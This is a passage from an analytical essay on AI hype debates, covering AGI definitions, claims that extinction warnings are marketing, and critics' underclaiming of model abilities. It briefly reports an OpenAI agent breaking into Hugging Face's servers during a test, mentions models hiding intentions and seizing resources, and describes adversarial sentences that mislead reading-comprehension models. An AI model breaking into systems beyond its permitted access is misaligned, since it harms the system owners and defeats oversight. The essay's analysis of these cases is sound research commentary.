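Blili-Hamelin and colleagues can't rule out that better definitions could rescue AGI as a goal. But they argue that people want the goal mostly because it unifies the field, which conflicts with having many goals. They also think the words "intelligence" and "general" are now so glamorous that even a careful definition won't keep the hype out.

People do pursue badly defined goals with good results, though. Doctors have worked for decades towards "curing cancer", which is many diseases, and the phrase helped raise money for research that led to treatments for some of them. In his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued that general methods that use growing computing power have repeatedly beaten methods built on researchers' own knowledge of a subject. That is an argument for aiming at generality even without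 an agreed definition, and the success of language models at translation, programming and mathematics has strengthened it a good deal.

DeepMind's record supports both sides. Its founders wanted AGI from the start, and their ambition attracted the people and money behind AlphaFold. But AlphaFold had a precise target, which was to predict the shapes of proteins that laboratories had measured but not yet published. A regular contest tested its predictions, so the researchers could tell whether they were making progress.

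Todd gives another reason to focus on human-level ability. AI that can do less than people is a tool that makes workers more productive, but a system that could do nearly everything a person does would be more like an addition to the workforce. If that difference is real, a word for the second kind of system is useful even if the boundary is blurry. He therefore objects to claims that AGI is already here, because they invite the reply that AGI turned out not to matter much.

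### Marcus on the Riemann result

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, which the mathematician Levent Alpöge found with Anthropic's Claude, revived the debate over AGI. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, called it "truly, genuinely amazing" two days later but denied that it meant AGI had arrived. If it had, he wrote, a human mathematician wouldn't have needed to guide the work for months. He added that Alpöge and Claude had relied on the proof-checking language Lean and its library of more than two million lines of mathematics. Biology, business and robotics have nothing similar. He compared the result to IBM's Deep Blue beating Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, an astonishing feat that didn't carry over to much else.

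His point about checking is the best of these. Reinforcement learning works well where software can score the answer, so an AI's success in mathematics is poor evidence that it can negotiate a contract. His point about guidance is weaker than he suggests. Hardly anyone could have proved the Riemann hypothesis even with expert guidance, and nobody concludes from this that people lack general intelligence. The comparison with Deep Blue is the weakest, because Deep Blue could only play chess, whereas Claude also writes software, translates and designs proteins with the help of specialised programs.

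Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades about the dangers of advanced AI, agrees with Marcus that such methods do best where results can be checked, but he draws nearly the opposite conclusion. In Mowshowitz (2026), *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, he expects the methods to work for "anything you can definitely test", including improving AI itself. He and Marcus disagree about how much of what matters can be checked, and a definition of AGI wouldn't settle that.

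The consultancy Forrester accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts. Marcus co-wrote *A Definition of AGI* with 32 others, but when Huang made his announcement, Marcus turned to a list of ten requirements from a bet, several of which look more like requirements for superintelligence. The complaint is fair about the list, but Marcus didn't need the list, because GPT-6 Astra very probably fails the definition he had already signed.

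### Ill-defined is not the same as unreachable

The absence of an agreed definition of AGI doesn't show that AI will stop short of what most people mean by it, just as cities exist even though nobody can say exactly how many inhabitants turn a town into a city. *Superintelligence Strategy* holds that there is "no clear finish line" for AGI, and still treats systems vastly more capable than people at virtually all tasks as a real prospect.

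Some critics argue that the goal is unreachable, at least by current methods. Van Rooij, Guest and four colleagues offered a mathematical proof in 2024. They imagined engineers who have unlimited data about how people behave in every situation and want to find a program that behaves approximately as people do. The proof showed that any method able to find such a program in a realistic amount of time could also quickly solve a class of problems for which most computer scientists believe no fast method exists. They concluded that nobody can build human-like AI by training on data.

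The computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy replied that the proof assumes too much about the data. It covers a learner that must cope with almost any pattern of behaviour, but human behaviour has a particular structure, and so do the networks trained on it. Learning it may therefore be feasible even if the worst case is not. He also pointed out that such a proof needs a precise definition of "human-like", which nobody has, so someone who thinks AGI is too vague to define can't also claim to have proved it impossible.

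Weizenbaum, who wrote ELIZA, argued in 1976 that intelligence is meaningless without reference to a particular field of thought and action. He called any argument over whether machines might surpass people in general intelligence "ill-framed and therefore sterile", including arguments that they never would.

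## The claim that warnings of catastrophe are a form of hype

People who argue over whether AGI has arrived are at least arguing about how capable the technology is. Critics of hype also object to people who warn that it may become capable enough to kill everyone. They think these warnings advertise the product, and their reasoning has four steps:

1. Anyone who warns that a product could end humanity implies that it is immensely powerful.
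2. Investors will pay more for shares in a company that they believe has such a product.
3. Politicians and reporters who are busy with extinction have less time for present harms, such as biased software and low pay for the people who label data.
4. Frightened officials turn for advice to the few large firms that build the technology, which can then steer them towards rules that suit those firms.

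*Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) collects versions of all four steps and adds that well-meaning academics and campaigners can unintentionally serve companies' interests.

### Criti-hype and the 2023 pause letter

Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" in 2021. He defined it as "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". Richard Seymour quotes this definition in *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (Jacobin, 2026).

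This argument is clearest when the product doesn't work. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024) applies it to software that supposedly reads people's emotions. Campaigners who warn that such software will manipulate whole populations have accepted the seller's claim that it works. A law against mass manipulation wouldn't help a job applicant whose emotions the software misreads. Early drafts of the EU's AI Act focused on mass manipulation until other campaigners drew attention back to the harm the software was already doing.

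Calling a warning "criti-hype" therefore assumes that its claims are inflated. A warning about a product that really is dangerous is simply criticism, however much attention it brings the maker.

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a charity whose major donors include Elon Musk's foundation, published an open letter. Musk and more than 1,000 others signed it, calling on laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. They asked whether people should develop "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", according to Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023).

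The letter cited the Stochastic Parrots paper, whose authors objected. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but said that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them, as quoted in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. They wanted regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices, according to DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. Mitchell also told Reuters, in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, that it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4. She was right, since the signatories asked for a halt without defining what had to stop.

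The letter is hard to explain as advertising, though, because its signatories asked companies to stop work and said that "unelected tech leaders" should not make such decisions. Goudarzi (2023) reported that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and more than 350 others signed a one-sentence statement that May, which placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. This statement fits the critics' account better, because the signatories who ran AI companies did not commit themselves to any action. Hanna and Bender wrote in Scientific American that the public and regulators "must not fall for this maneuver".

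Hanna and Bender pair "boosters", who promise that AI will bring abundance, with "doomers", who fear that it will destroy humanity, because both expect machines to gain superhuman power. *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole* (Bender and Hanna, 2026) extends this argument to Senator Bernie Sanders, describing a panel he hosted on AI as an existential threat as part of his "descent into doomerism". The two camps do share that assumption, but boosters want to build AI faster while many doomers want laws to stop its development, and Sanders is hard to portray as a promoter of AI.

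### The Coxon resignation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher, posted that he was leaving Anthropic. He wrote that Anthropic and his previous employer, OpenAI, were "gambling with our lives", and that people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He added that this was "not a marketing stunt".

Both companies were then considering selling shares to the public. In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, Serazio (2026), who studies media at Boston College, replied that a warning can be real and still be advertising. Serazio thinks investors who pay record prices for a company expect its technology to be equally exceptional, and assume that a technology able to wipe out civilisation can also handle their emails. Salvaggio also linked warnings of catastrophe to share prices.

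Gebru instead interpreted the warnings as claims about who should be in charge. In Duran (2026), *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)*, she described their "coded message" as saying that the machine god will bring utopia if the right people control it and an apocalypse if anyone else does.

AI enthusiasts also dismiss warnings of catastrophe as marketing. In *The death of humanity*, Messer (2026) told readers that everyone selling them the story of human extinction "is selling you something", but then made a sales pitch too, promising "the most magical age in human history".

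The charge often conflates three claims: that the warning is false, that the person giving it doesn't believe it, and that it helps AI companies. Each can be true without the others. An insurer who warns a village about floods may sell more policies as a result, but he may also believe the warning, and it may be correct.

### Whether the warnings are true

A company's motive for repeating a warning is not evidence about whether the warning is true. Showing that a warning is false requires arguments about the technology, which some critics make.

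Seymour argues that a language model has no goals of its own, any more than a thermostat does. He allows that the intentional stance can be useful, but objects when researchers treat a goal they have ascribed to a model as a real cause that could lead it to hide its intentions and seize resources. This is a fair warning about vocabulary, but a system without goals in Seymour's sense can still be dangerous. A chess program has none and still beats human players. The OpenAI software that broke into Hugging Face's servers during a test did so whether or not it had goals in any deeper sense. The incident is good evidence that agents can do harm nobody asked for, but very weak evidence that they could exterminate a species.

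The evidence on the other side is thin as well. Evan Hubinger, who works on safety at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. Ball reports in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, called that "not unreasonable" on British television. Nobody can calculate such a figure from past cases, so it is a judgement. In a remark quoted by Salvaggio, Coxon also pointed out that science fiction writers keep imagining machines taking over. But novelists need conflict to sell stories, so they would have reason to imagine this even if it were unlikely.

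Ball complains that journalists assumed the people who make the technology must know best, and he reports Bender's objection to "how expertise is being constructed" in the coverage. People who work on a model learn a lot about what it can do and how its developers test it, but much less about how governments, armies or biologists would respond to a dangerous one. Marcus draws this distinction in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans by 2030* (2026). He rejects the extinction scenario, but thinks Coxon was in a position to report what staff at the two companies believe.

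### Whether the people giving them believe them

The claim that the warnings are insincere is the weakest of the three, and several critics don't make it. Seymour doesn't doubt that Coxon and Hubinger speak in good faith, and Serazio says the warnings help to sell AI "intentional or not".

Gebru's own recollections suggest that Musk, at least, was sincere. She remembers asking him in 2015 why he worried more about AI than about climate change, and he answered that climate change would not kill everyone but AI could. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) points out that he gave $10 million to keep AI beneficial two years before anyone accused him of raising the alarm for gain. Since he gave the money before he had much to sell, his fear was probably real.

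What he and others did next looks worse. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, notes that none of the executives who called for a pause in 2023 paused. Seymour explains that they can believe in the danger and keep building because they think worse people will build the technology if conscientious people don't. This reasoning is convenient for anyone who wants to build AI, which is a reason to distrust it but doesn't show that anyone is pretending.

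Kayser-Bril also contrasts AI companies with cigarette makers, who from 1953 answered evidence of harm by asking for more research, and with the nuclear industry, which has always played down the risk of disaster. He concludes that AI companies are using a new strategy. The contrast could equally mean that firms normally expect talk of danger to hurt them, in which case the simplest explanation for AI companies' warnings is that some people in AI are frightened.

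Other warnings come from people who gave up a position or never had one. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak more freely. Critics tried to play down what Coxon had given up. Tenbarge (2026), in *I don’t believe AI will kill us all*, repeated a report that Coxon had worked at Anthropic for about six weeks. Marcus replied that Coxon had spent about three years at Anthropic and OpenAI, mostly on a technical team at OpenAI.

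In *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all*, Forlini (2026) made a better complaint, that Coxon hadn't said what anyone should do. On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, gave an answer in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026). This advice is hard to see as marketing for those companies, since they need researchers.

Outsiders have interests too. Redwood Research, a non-profit that investigated the Hugging Face break-in, has a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, whose next wave of funding depends on AI companies' share sales, according to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026). Both people who warn about extinction and critics such as Bender and Hanna sell books.

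### Whether they help the companies

Anthropic sold about $81 billion of shares on 19 November, ten weeks after Coxon's post, in what the Associated Press called the biggest such sale ever. Talk of extinction evidently didn't frighten investors away. It is unclear whether such talk attracted them, because Anthropic's models were also improving quickly and nobody knows what the shares would have fetched without the warnings.

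Gebru's account of the share sales is too flexible. In the interview published two weeks before Anthropic's sale, she said the companies were amplifying the rhetoric because of the coming sales, but also that they were now using it as "an excuse not to IPO". If her theory explains both selling and not selling, no decision about shares could be evidence against it.

Serazio studied more than 70 television commercials for AI and found themes such as efficiency and empowerment for entrepreneurs. The commercials show AI organising a book club or writing a child's fan letter. If fear does sell AI, it seems to sell it to investors rather than customers. The public mood had soured after the Hugging Face break-in, as Ara (2026) reported, and the executives' own talk of danger made it worse. Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000 celebrated the November elections as a rejection of "AI boosters and data center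 buildout". Voters had other reasons, such as electricity bills, but if fear of AI contributed, the warnings did the industry some harm.

The claim about regulation has two versions, which critics rarely separate. One is that large firms want strict rules because small rivals can't afford to comply, and the other is that they want to avoid binding rules by offering promises instead. Gebru makes the second argument in Goodman (2026), *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs*, saying that executives lobby for "self-policing" to avoid being held liable under existing laws. She spoke two days after executives including Musk and Anthropic's Dario Amodei joined President Trump at the White House to sign voluntary safety standards.

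The industry's political spending fits her version and counts against the other. Leading the Future, a campaign group backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, spent tens of millions of dollars, partly against candidates who favoured stricter regulation. *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had promised the group $50 million, but that he withdrew his support after a backlash. Firms that hoped to use strict laws against smaller rivals would not pay to defeat the politicians proposing them. But the industry isn't united, and the people who fund such campaigns are often not the ones who warn about extinction.

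### Whether they crowd out present harms

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether warnings of catastrophe draw attention away from AI's immediate harms in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three survey experiments with 10,800 people in total, they showed participants headlines about catastrophic risks from AI, its immediate effects on society, or its benefits. The catastrophe headlines made people worry more about catastrophe but no less about immediate harms, which already worried them considerably more than catastrophe did.

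This is strong evidence against the idea that fear of extinction makes people worry less about other things. It is weaker evidence about parliaments and newsrooms, where time is limited. Sinha counts at least one episode a year since the 2023 letter in which safety fears have taken over the policy debate. An essay from the LPE Project, a network of legal scholars, argues that prophecies about AI are distracting policymakers from a financial bubble.

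Kayser-Bril gives the most specific example. He finds no mention of societal collapse among the risks the European Commission listed in 2021. In September 2023 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the extinction statement and praised the voluntary rules that companies had designed in the United States. A few months later, he writes, she pushed to weaken much of the AI Act. The order of events suggests a link, but companies also had ordinary commercial reasons to lobby against the law. The EU still passed it, including rules on present uses such as crime prediction.

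People can also neglect present harms without fearing extinction. According to the National Education Policy Center's *Start Where the Pain Is*, Vinsel complained in 2024 that academics who publicly condemn the damage technology does often choose to study the latest hyped inventions, which few people yet use. The charge of neglecting present harms applies to some of the industry's opponents as well as to the people they call doomers.

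## The objection that critics understate what models can do

Anyone who wants the public to look at what AI does today has to describe it accurately. A year before ChatGPT, Samuel Bowman, a language researcher then at New York University, warned that many of his colleagues were not doing this. In *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (Bowman, 2021), which appeared at a leading conference in his field in 2022, he argued that researchers embarrassed by hype had started to make negative claims that the evidence didn't support either.

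He also thought hype did harm, and gave as an example a 2018 paper that claimed machine translation had reached human parity. But he wanted peer reviewers to check pessimistic claims as strictly as optimistic ones, even when they sound modest.

### How a 2017 failure became a "current" one

One of Bowman's main examples begins with SQuAD, a test in which software reads a paragraph and answers a question by picking out words from it. In 2017 Robin Jia and Percy Liang showed that they could fool such software by adding a misleading sentence. In their best-known case, the paragraph said that John Elway had won Super Bowl XXXIII at the age of 38. They added that a quarterback called Jeff Dean had worn number 37 in "Champ Bowl XXXIV". When asked who was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, a system that had correctly answered Elway now answered Jeff Dean, while human readers could still cope with the added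 sentences.

The table gives Bowman's figures for the best system that Jia and Liang tested and for two later systems. The scores run from 0 to 100 and measure how closely the words of a system's answer match those of the correct answer.

| System | Year | Original paragraphs | Misleading sentence, easier version | Misleading sentence, harder version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoNet | 2017 | 81 | 50 | 39 |
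| BERT | 2018 | 87 | 72 | 64 |
| XLNet | 2019 | 89 | 77 | 69 |

ReasoNet was trained on SQuAD's questions. BERT and XLNet were first pretrained on large amounts of text, which by 2019 had cut the error rate on the misleading paragraphs roughly in half.

In 2020 Tal Linzen cited the 2017 result in an award-winning paper as evidence that "current deep learning systems" behaved unpredictably, and unlike people, on unfamiliar cases. His claim wasn't plainly false, since sentences that rarely confuse human readers still lowered XLNet's score by 20 points. But he didn't mention in the passage that the evidence came from a kind of system researchers had largely abandoned.

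Bowman knew of no scores on these paragraphs for the best models of 2021. The paragraphs have now been online for nine years, and a 2026 model's training data very probably include them, so a fair test would need new ones. Still, it would be surprising if the sentence about Jeff Dean misled a model that can navigate a large program.

The same delay affects research on models' weaknesses. Bowman took ten papers at random from the analysis track of a 2021 conference. None examined a model newer than summer 2019, and five examined only BERT. Some delay is unavoidable because careful analysis takes time. But researchers could have run the same methods on newer models with almost no changes, and the results could have been very different. On one set of common-sense questions, BERT did slightly worse than chance, while DeBERTa got 96% right. A reviewer of the literature will therefore find the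 successes of the latest systems next to the failures of systems from three years earlier, and the successes will look fake if the reviewer misses the dates.

### Tests made of a model's mistakes

Some researchers build tests by paying people to write questions that a particular model gets wrong. Suppose a model answers 98 of 100 questions correctly and the researchers keep only the other two. The model will score 0% on the resulting test, although its ability hasn't changed, and similar models will also do badly. Bowman points out that one could build such a test against a careful human, because people who label sentences often disagree over matters of judgement. These tests are useful for finding weaknesses, but the raw score is almost no guide to how often a model fails in ordinary use.

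Researchers cited these scores as though it did. Yixin Nie and colleagues published a well-known test of this kind in 2020, and another team cited it for the claim that language models "do not take into account the presence of negation in sentences". Bowman also criticises the Stochastic Parrots paper, which relied on results from data that other researchers had filtered by removing examples that weak models found easy. The paper described this as removing "spurious cues" and cited the results as evidence that no language understanding was taking place. Such filtering can lower scores by an arbitrary amount, so the results couldn't support so broad a conclusion.

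Bowman accepted Bender and Koller's argument about the octopus for some definitions of meaning, but objected to how other writers used it. For example, Myeongjun Jang and Thomas Lukasiewicz cited it as a reason to adopt a new training technique. But their technique still trained the model on text alone, so if Bender and Koller are right, it couldn't have helped. They had treated a claim about the limits of learning from text as a fixable fault in recent models.

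### The harms Bowman expected

Bowman thought that underclaiming would make researchers less credible to the people they most need to persuade. Suppose a researcher tells an employer that its CV-screening software doesn't understand language, but the employer has seen it pick good candidates. When the same researcher warns that the software marks women down, the employer has a reason to ignore the warning, even if it is true. Models are often useful to the people who run them and harmful to others, so exaggerating the models' failures is a poor way to protect the people harmed.

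He also expected underclaiming to leave people unprepared for better systems, whose effects on education, medicine and law he thought would far exceed those of the language software of the time. He considered catastrophe possible, and noted that researchers who worried about it had little contact with language researchers. If their fears were unfounded, he wrote, it would be valuable for language researchers to correct them, but they could do so only if they described current systems reliably.

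Bowman didn't measure either harm. The credibility argument is plausible because people generally stop listening to someone who contradicts what they can see. It is harder to say whether underclaiming delayed preparation for ChatGPT, since companies and governments had many other reasons to be unprepared.

He recommends that anyone who reports a failure say what kind of model failed, whether it is much weaker than the best available, and whether the test's designers set out to trick it. He deliberately did not propose a matching rule for successes, because developers make sure that a new model keeps the old one's successes but try to remove its failures.

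### Whether researchers have stopped

Underclaiming has probably become easier since 2021, because models improve faster than journals publish. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) identified 18,574 papers from 2022 to early 2026 that tested language models in fields such as medicine, law and education. They placed each tested model on a capability index from the research group Epoch AI, on which GPT-5 scores 150, and compared it with the best model publicly available at the time of the test. The median paper tested a model 10.45 points behind the best one. That gap is wider than the 7.9 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, and it was growing by about four points a year.

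They estimate that 52.5% of the abstracts nevertheless drew conclusions about AI as a category. In a hypothetical example, researchers test GPT-4o mini on medical cases, without tools or reasoning mode, and write in the abstract that language models fail at diagnosis. A newspaper shortens this to "AI fails at clinical diagnosis", and a doctor reads both and reasonably concludes that no AI system can diagnose patients.

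The 10.45-point figure is uncertain because most papers don't say when the tests took place, so Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate the dates. Among the 746 papers that did give a date, the median gap was 3.52 points. Gringras and Salahshoor also caution that "Distance from the frontier is not distance from truth", since nobody has rerun the studies on better models. They predicted a difference between positive and negative findings, but the data didn't confirm it. The audit shows that the literature lags behind the technology, but not that researchers are biased towards bad news.

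The lag is worst in some of the most rigorous research. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026), in *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, looked at 11,628 medical publications. On average, the newest model that a study named was about four months old at publication in early 2023 and about eighteen months old by mid-2026. In the median randomised trial it was 21 months old. Bin Tareaf and colleagues found that trials differed from other studies because of the models they tested, not because trials are slow. Of the randomised trials that named a model, 62% tested one from a family that its developer no longer updates, compared with 16% of preprints. Trials of model families still being updated were no further behind than other studies, though there were only 22 of them. The figures may overstate the problem, because the team seems to have counted studies that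 mention only "ChatGPT" as using GPT-3.5, although ChatGPT has since run on newer models.

An old study can still be useful. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026), an audit of 40 publications, recommends separating what a study measured at the time from what it implies about the present. Many hospitals and schools also use cheap or outdated models, so a study of GPT-4o mini may be more relevant to them than a study of the best model.

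*The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) treats underclaiming as a reasonable corrective to hype, but one that tends to miss gradual improvement. It remarks that the 2018 claim of human parity in translation, one of Bowman's own examples, looked much more reasonable by 2025. The claim was still an exaggeration in 2018, because a claim about what a system can do has to be true when someone makes it.

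### Piper's charge of "highbrow misinformation"

Bowman was writing for other researchers, but the journalist Kelsey Piper made a similar objection for a general audience in The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026). She criticized a June 2025 Atlantic article in which Tyler Austin Harper called AI a con. Harper wrote that language models produce text "not by thinking" but by making informed guesses about which word comes next.

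Piper calls this highbrow misinformation, a term she took from the philosopher Joseph Heath. In *Highbrow climate misinformation*, Heath applies it to claims that circulate among educated people and are accurate in the small print but misleading as presented. For example, one study estimated that economic output in 2100 would be 46% lower because of climate change. Readers take this to mean that people will be poorer than they are today, but the study compared 2100 with and without climate change, and in both cases the economy is larger than today's.

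The objection applies to some of what critics write. Bender and Inie wrote in *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'* (January 2026) that AI "does not actually answer your questions." This is correct if an answer requires a speaker who means it, but someone who has never used a chatbot could easily take it to mean that typing in a question is pointless.

One of Piper's arguments is that almost all of a chatbot's intelligent behaviour comes from the work done after pretraining. She installed GPT-2, a small model from 2019 with no training after pretraining, and typed "who was the president in 1880". It continued the sentence with invented details about a president who resigned. Today's chatbots answer the question, and when she asked for the answer in iambic pentameter, one wrote a poem about Rutherford B. Hayes.

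That goes too far. Her example, GPT-2, differs from a current chatbot in size as well as tuning, which Piper partly admits when she calls it a very weak predictor. The untuned version of Llama 3.1 405B, a much larger model, correctly names the president in 2006, although it then rambles. Using GPT-2 to show what prediction alone can achieve is a mild case of the mistake Bowman described. Piper is right that instruction tuning and reinforcement learning make a chatbot behave very differently from a base model, but it isn't clear how much of the chatbot's ability comes from them.

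Her readers replied that every language model, at every stage of training, still predicts the next token, and that tuning only shifts the probabilities. This is the most common defence of the parrot metaphor, and it is accurate as a description. Lin, who thinks "just autocomplete" is a misconception, agrees that each call to a model predicts the next token. He adds that when software feeds the results of the model's actions back to it, the whole system can make decisions. A chess program also produces one move at a time, whether it plays well or badly.

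In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander argues that this reply confuses levels of description. People are also predictors at some level, he says, since the brain constantly predicts its next sensory input. His point about levels does not depend on the theory of the brain behind this comparison.

segyges, in *polly wants a better argument*, finds a more specific problem. If the argument of the 2021 paper covers only systems trained to predict strings of text, it no longer covers the leading ones, and segyges compares it to proving that television is impossible because telegraphs can't carry video. Critics can widen the definition, but then they need a new argument.

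Piper's other argument is based on what agents do. While drafting the essay, she asked Claude to find a base model that would run on her modest laptop, and within five minutes it had installed GPT-2. Claude was also altering a video game for her and had added about three dozen minor characters. When the game crashed, she told Claude there was a screenshot of the error on her desktop. It found the screenshot, read the message and changed the code, and the game then worked.

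Piper is one user, and one of her readers reported the opposite experience. He had used Claude through a different coding tool to add a major feature to a project, and spent so long hunting for subtle bugs that he broke even at best. Neither account shows how often such systems succeed. But Piper's is enough to refute Harper's claim that they are not smart "in any meaningful or recognizably human sense of the word", because a single good counterexample disproves a denial that broad.

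Piper still thinks it is reasonable to doubt that AI will transform the labour market. In a later essay, quoted in Pixel Envy's *Ed Zitron Is Not an A.I. Skeptic*, she criticised the writer Ed Zitron for doubting everything at once, including AI's usefulness, its revenue and the construction of data centres. She argues that someone who doubts all of these equally can't tell which doubt is most likely to be justified.

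### Newton's two camps

The objection can itself become unfair, as an earlier version of the dispute shows. In Platformer's *The phony comforts of AI skepticism* (December 2024), the technology journalist Casey Newton divided AI's critics into those who think it is "fake and sucks" and those who think it is "real and dangerous". He put himself in the second group and accused the first of fixating on what AI gets wrong, such as counting the letters in "strawberry", while ignoring what it can do.

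Some of his evidence was weak, such as the money that technology companies were spending, which can reflect hype as easily as ability. His best evidence was a retest of prompts Gary Marcus had published that GPT-2 and GPT-3 failed. They included arithmetic and everyday problems to which GPT-3 proposed absurd solutions. By 2023 GPT-4 got them all right.

In *Hard-forked! Casey Newton's distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism*, Marcus answered that a model can learn a published example without learning to avoid that class of error. Unlike most of the other replies, this one addresses Bowman's point. Marcus accepts that the old failures are gone but claims that the weakness remains, which anyone can test by writing new questions of the same type. His answer also explains why retesting on the original prompts isn't enough. But in 2024 Marcus wrote that none of the weaknesses he and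 Ernest Davis had listed in 2020, including mathematical reasoning, was anywhere near solved. That is very hard to defend for mathematics now that Claude has helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

Newton also misdescribed his main target, Marcus, by associating him with the view that superintelligence may never arrive and that language models will go the way of NFTs, the digital collectibles whose market collapsed. Marcus thinks that general AI will come, though not soon, and that language models will be one part of it. Newton conceded later in the essay that Marcus doesn't quite say that AI is fake. Marcus listed 15 other critics whom the essay never mentioned, including Bender, and Cognitive Resonance's *Who and What comprise AI Skepticism?* set out to describe how varied AI skeptics are. Newton was right that some people dismiss AI this way, but he needed to quote them.

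Several critics argue that AI can perform badly and still be dangerous. Disconnect's *Dismissing critics has “real and dangerous” consequences* makes this case, and Marcus points out that software with no grasp of facts is well suited to propaganda. They are right, which is also a good reason for critics to say exactly which claim they are making, that AI performs badly or that it is dangerous.

### Whether ridicule helps

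Dave Karpf, an academic who writes about technology companies' promises, admits to having posted things close to "AI is fake and it sucks" while laughing at a headline. He argues in *Weighing in on Casey Newton's "AI is fake and sucks" debate* that ridicule is appropriate for powerful people such as Sam Altman, and that it is unfair to judge critics by their most flippant remarks when they have also written serious ones. That defence works for social media posts but less well for Bender and Hanna, who call ridicule part of their method and carried it over from their podcast into *The AI Con*.

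In his LLRX *Book Review* of *The AI Con*, a lawyer who writes about legal technology accepts much of what the book says about energy use and underfunded social services. He also enjoys its mockery of executives who warn of human extinction while resisting regulation. But he compares the book's phrase "mathy maths" to an insult invented by a frustrated schoolchild, and thinks such names undermine its credibility. He finds *AI Snake Oil* more convincing, largely because Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that generative AI is already useful.

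His most telling example comes from an interview that Bender and Hanna gave to the podcaster Alex Kantrowitz, who mentioned that ChatGPT had helped him make the most of a short trip to Paris. They told him to look at French newspapers and ask people in the city for tips, though he doesn't speak French. The reviewer is an AI enthusiast who believes the technology would have made him a better teacher, so he was unlikely to love the book. Still, Kantrowitz was in a better position than his guests to know whether the advice had been useful on his own holiday.

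Some people who share the critics' concerns also doubt their method. The technologist Anil Dash, whom Willison (2025) quotes, agrees with the substance of nearly every common criticism of AI but says that "condescending rants" have done nothing to slow its adoption. This doesn't show that politeness would have worked better, and neither side has run an experiment. Bowman's reasoning about the employer suggests that ridicule is likely to backfire when it treats the product as worthless, because people who use chatbots will conclude that the critic hasn't tried it. A joke about a chief executive's promise to solve physics wouldn't hurt the critic's credibility with them.

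Critics are mocked too. Marcus says that ridicule from Altman, Musk and others has brought him hate mail from their followers. Critics can also be hard on allies. In February 2026 Benjamin Riley, who writes *Cognitive Resonance*, published *In defense of stochastic parrots*, in which he defends the metaphor but tells fellow sceptics to stop denying that language models are useful. Bender and Mitchell objected strongly to being called AI sceptics and to his description of their paper. He corrected the description but kept the label, and wrote that abuse from strangers had given him some sympathy for Newton.

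### Power and harm

Karpf's main reply is that companies' mistakes matter more than critics' because companies have more power. He argues that Musk was trying to block a public project that competed with one of his companies when he promised a new transport system that would make high-speed rail pointless. A scholar who underrates GPT-4 can't do anything comparable. This is a good reason for reporters to spend more of their time checking companies, and Bowman himself thought that hype was probably worst in corporate publicity and the media. But it doesn't answer Bowman's complaint, which was that certain published claims were false. The imbalance of power even strengthens his case, because academic critics lack companies' money and lobbyists and depend mostly on being believed.

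Other critics reply that the harm doesn't depend on how well AI works. Blix and Glimmer, who are severe critics of AI, call the focus on hype "dangerously inadequate" in *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us*, because governments are revoking visas after software flags what people have said. Riley says that chatbots harm education because they are useful, since they do the thinking that pupils need to do for themselves. These arguments don't excuse false claims about what AI can do, but they remove the motive for making them, since a critic who opposes automated visa decisions on principle doesn't need to insist that the software is bad at reading.

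In other cases the harm comes from a technology's failures, so critics need to be right about what it can do. Karpf's example is ShotSpotter, which sells police a system of microphones for locating gunfire. In 2012 the New York Times reported on the privacy questions it raised, largely assuming that it worked. In 2024 the paper reported an audit that found the system wasted New York officers' time. Police departments had meanwhile spent millions on it and, in Karpf's account, harassed many Black residents because of its errors. The audit was hard to dismiss because it examined the product police were using.

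## Which forecasts and criticisms held up

By December 2026 critics of AI had made enough claims with dates attached for people to go back and check, though the evidence needed depends on the claim. No experiment settles whether a language model means what it writes, since people disagree about what meaning is. A claim that software can't do a task is disproved as soon as software does it. Claims about jobs and share prices take years to check, and both jobs and share prices depend on much besides AI.

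AI's enthusiasts have also made poor forecasts. In 2016 Hinton said that people should "stop training radiologists now" because deep learning would outperform them within five years. Marcus opened his 2022 essay "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" with this remark and noted that AI had not yet replaced a single radiologist.

### Marcus's wall

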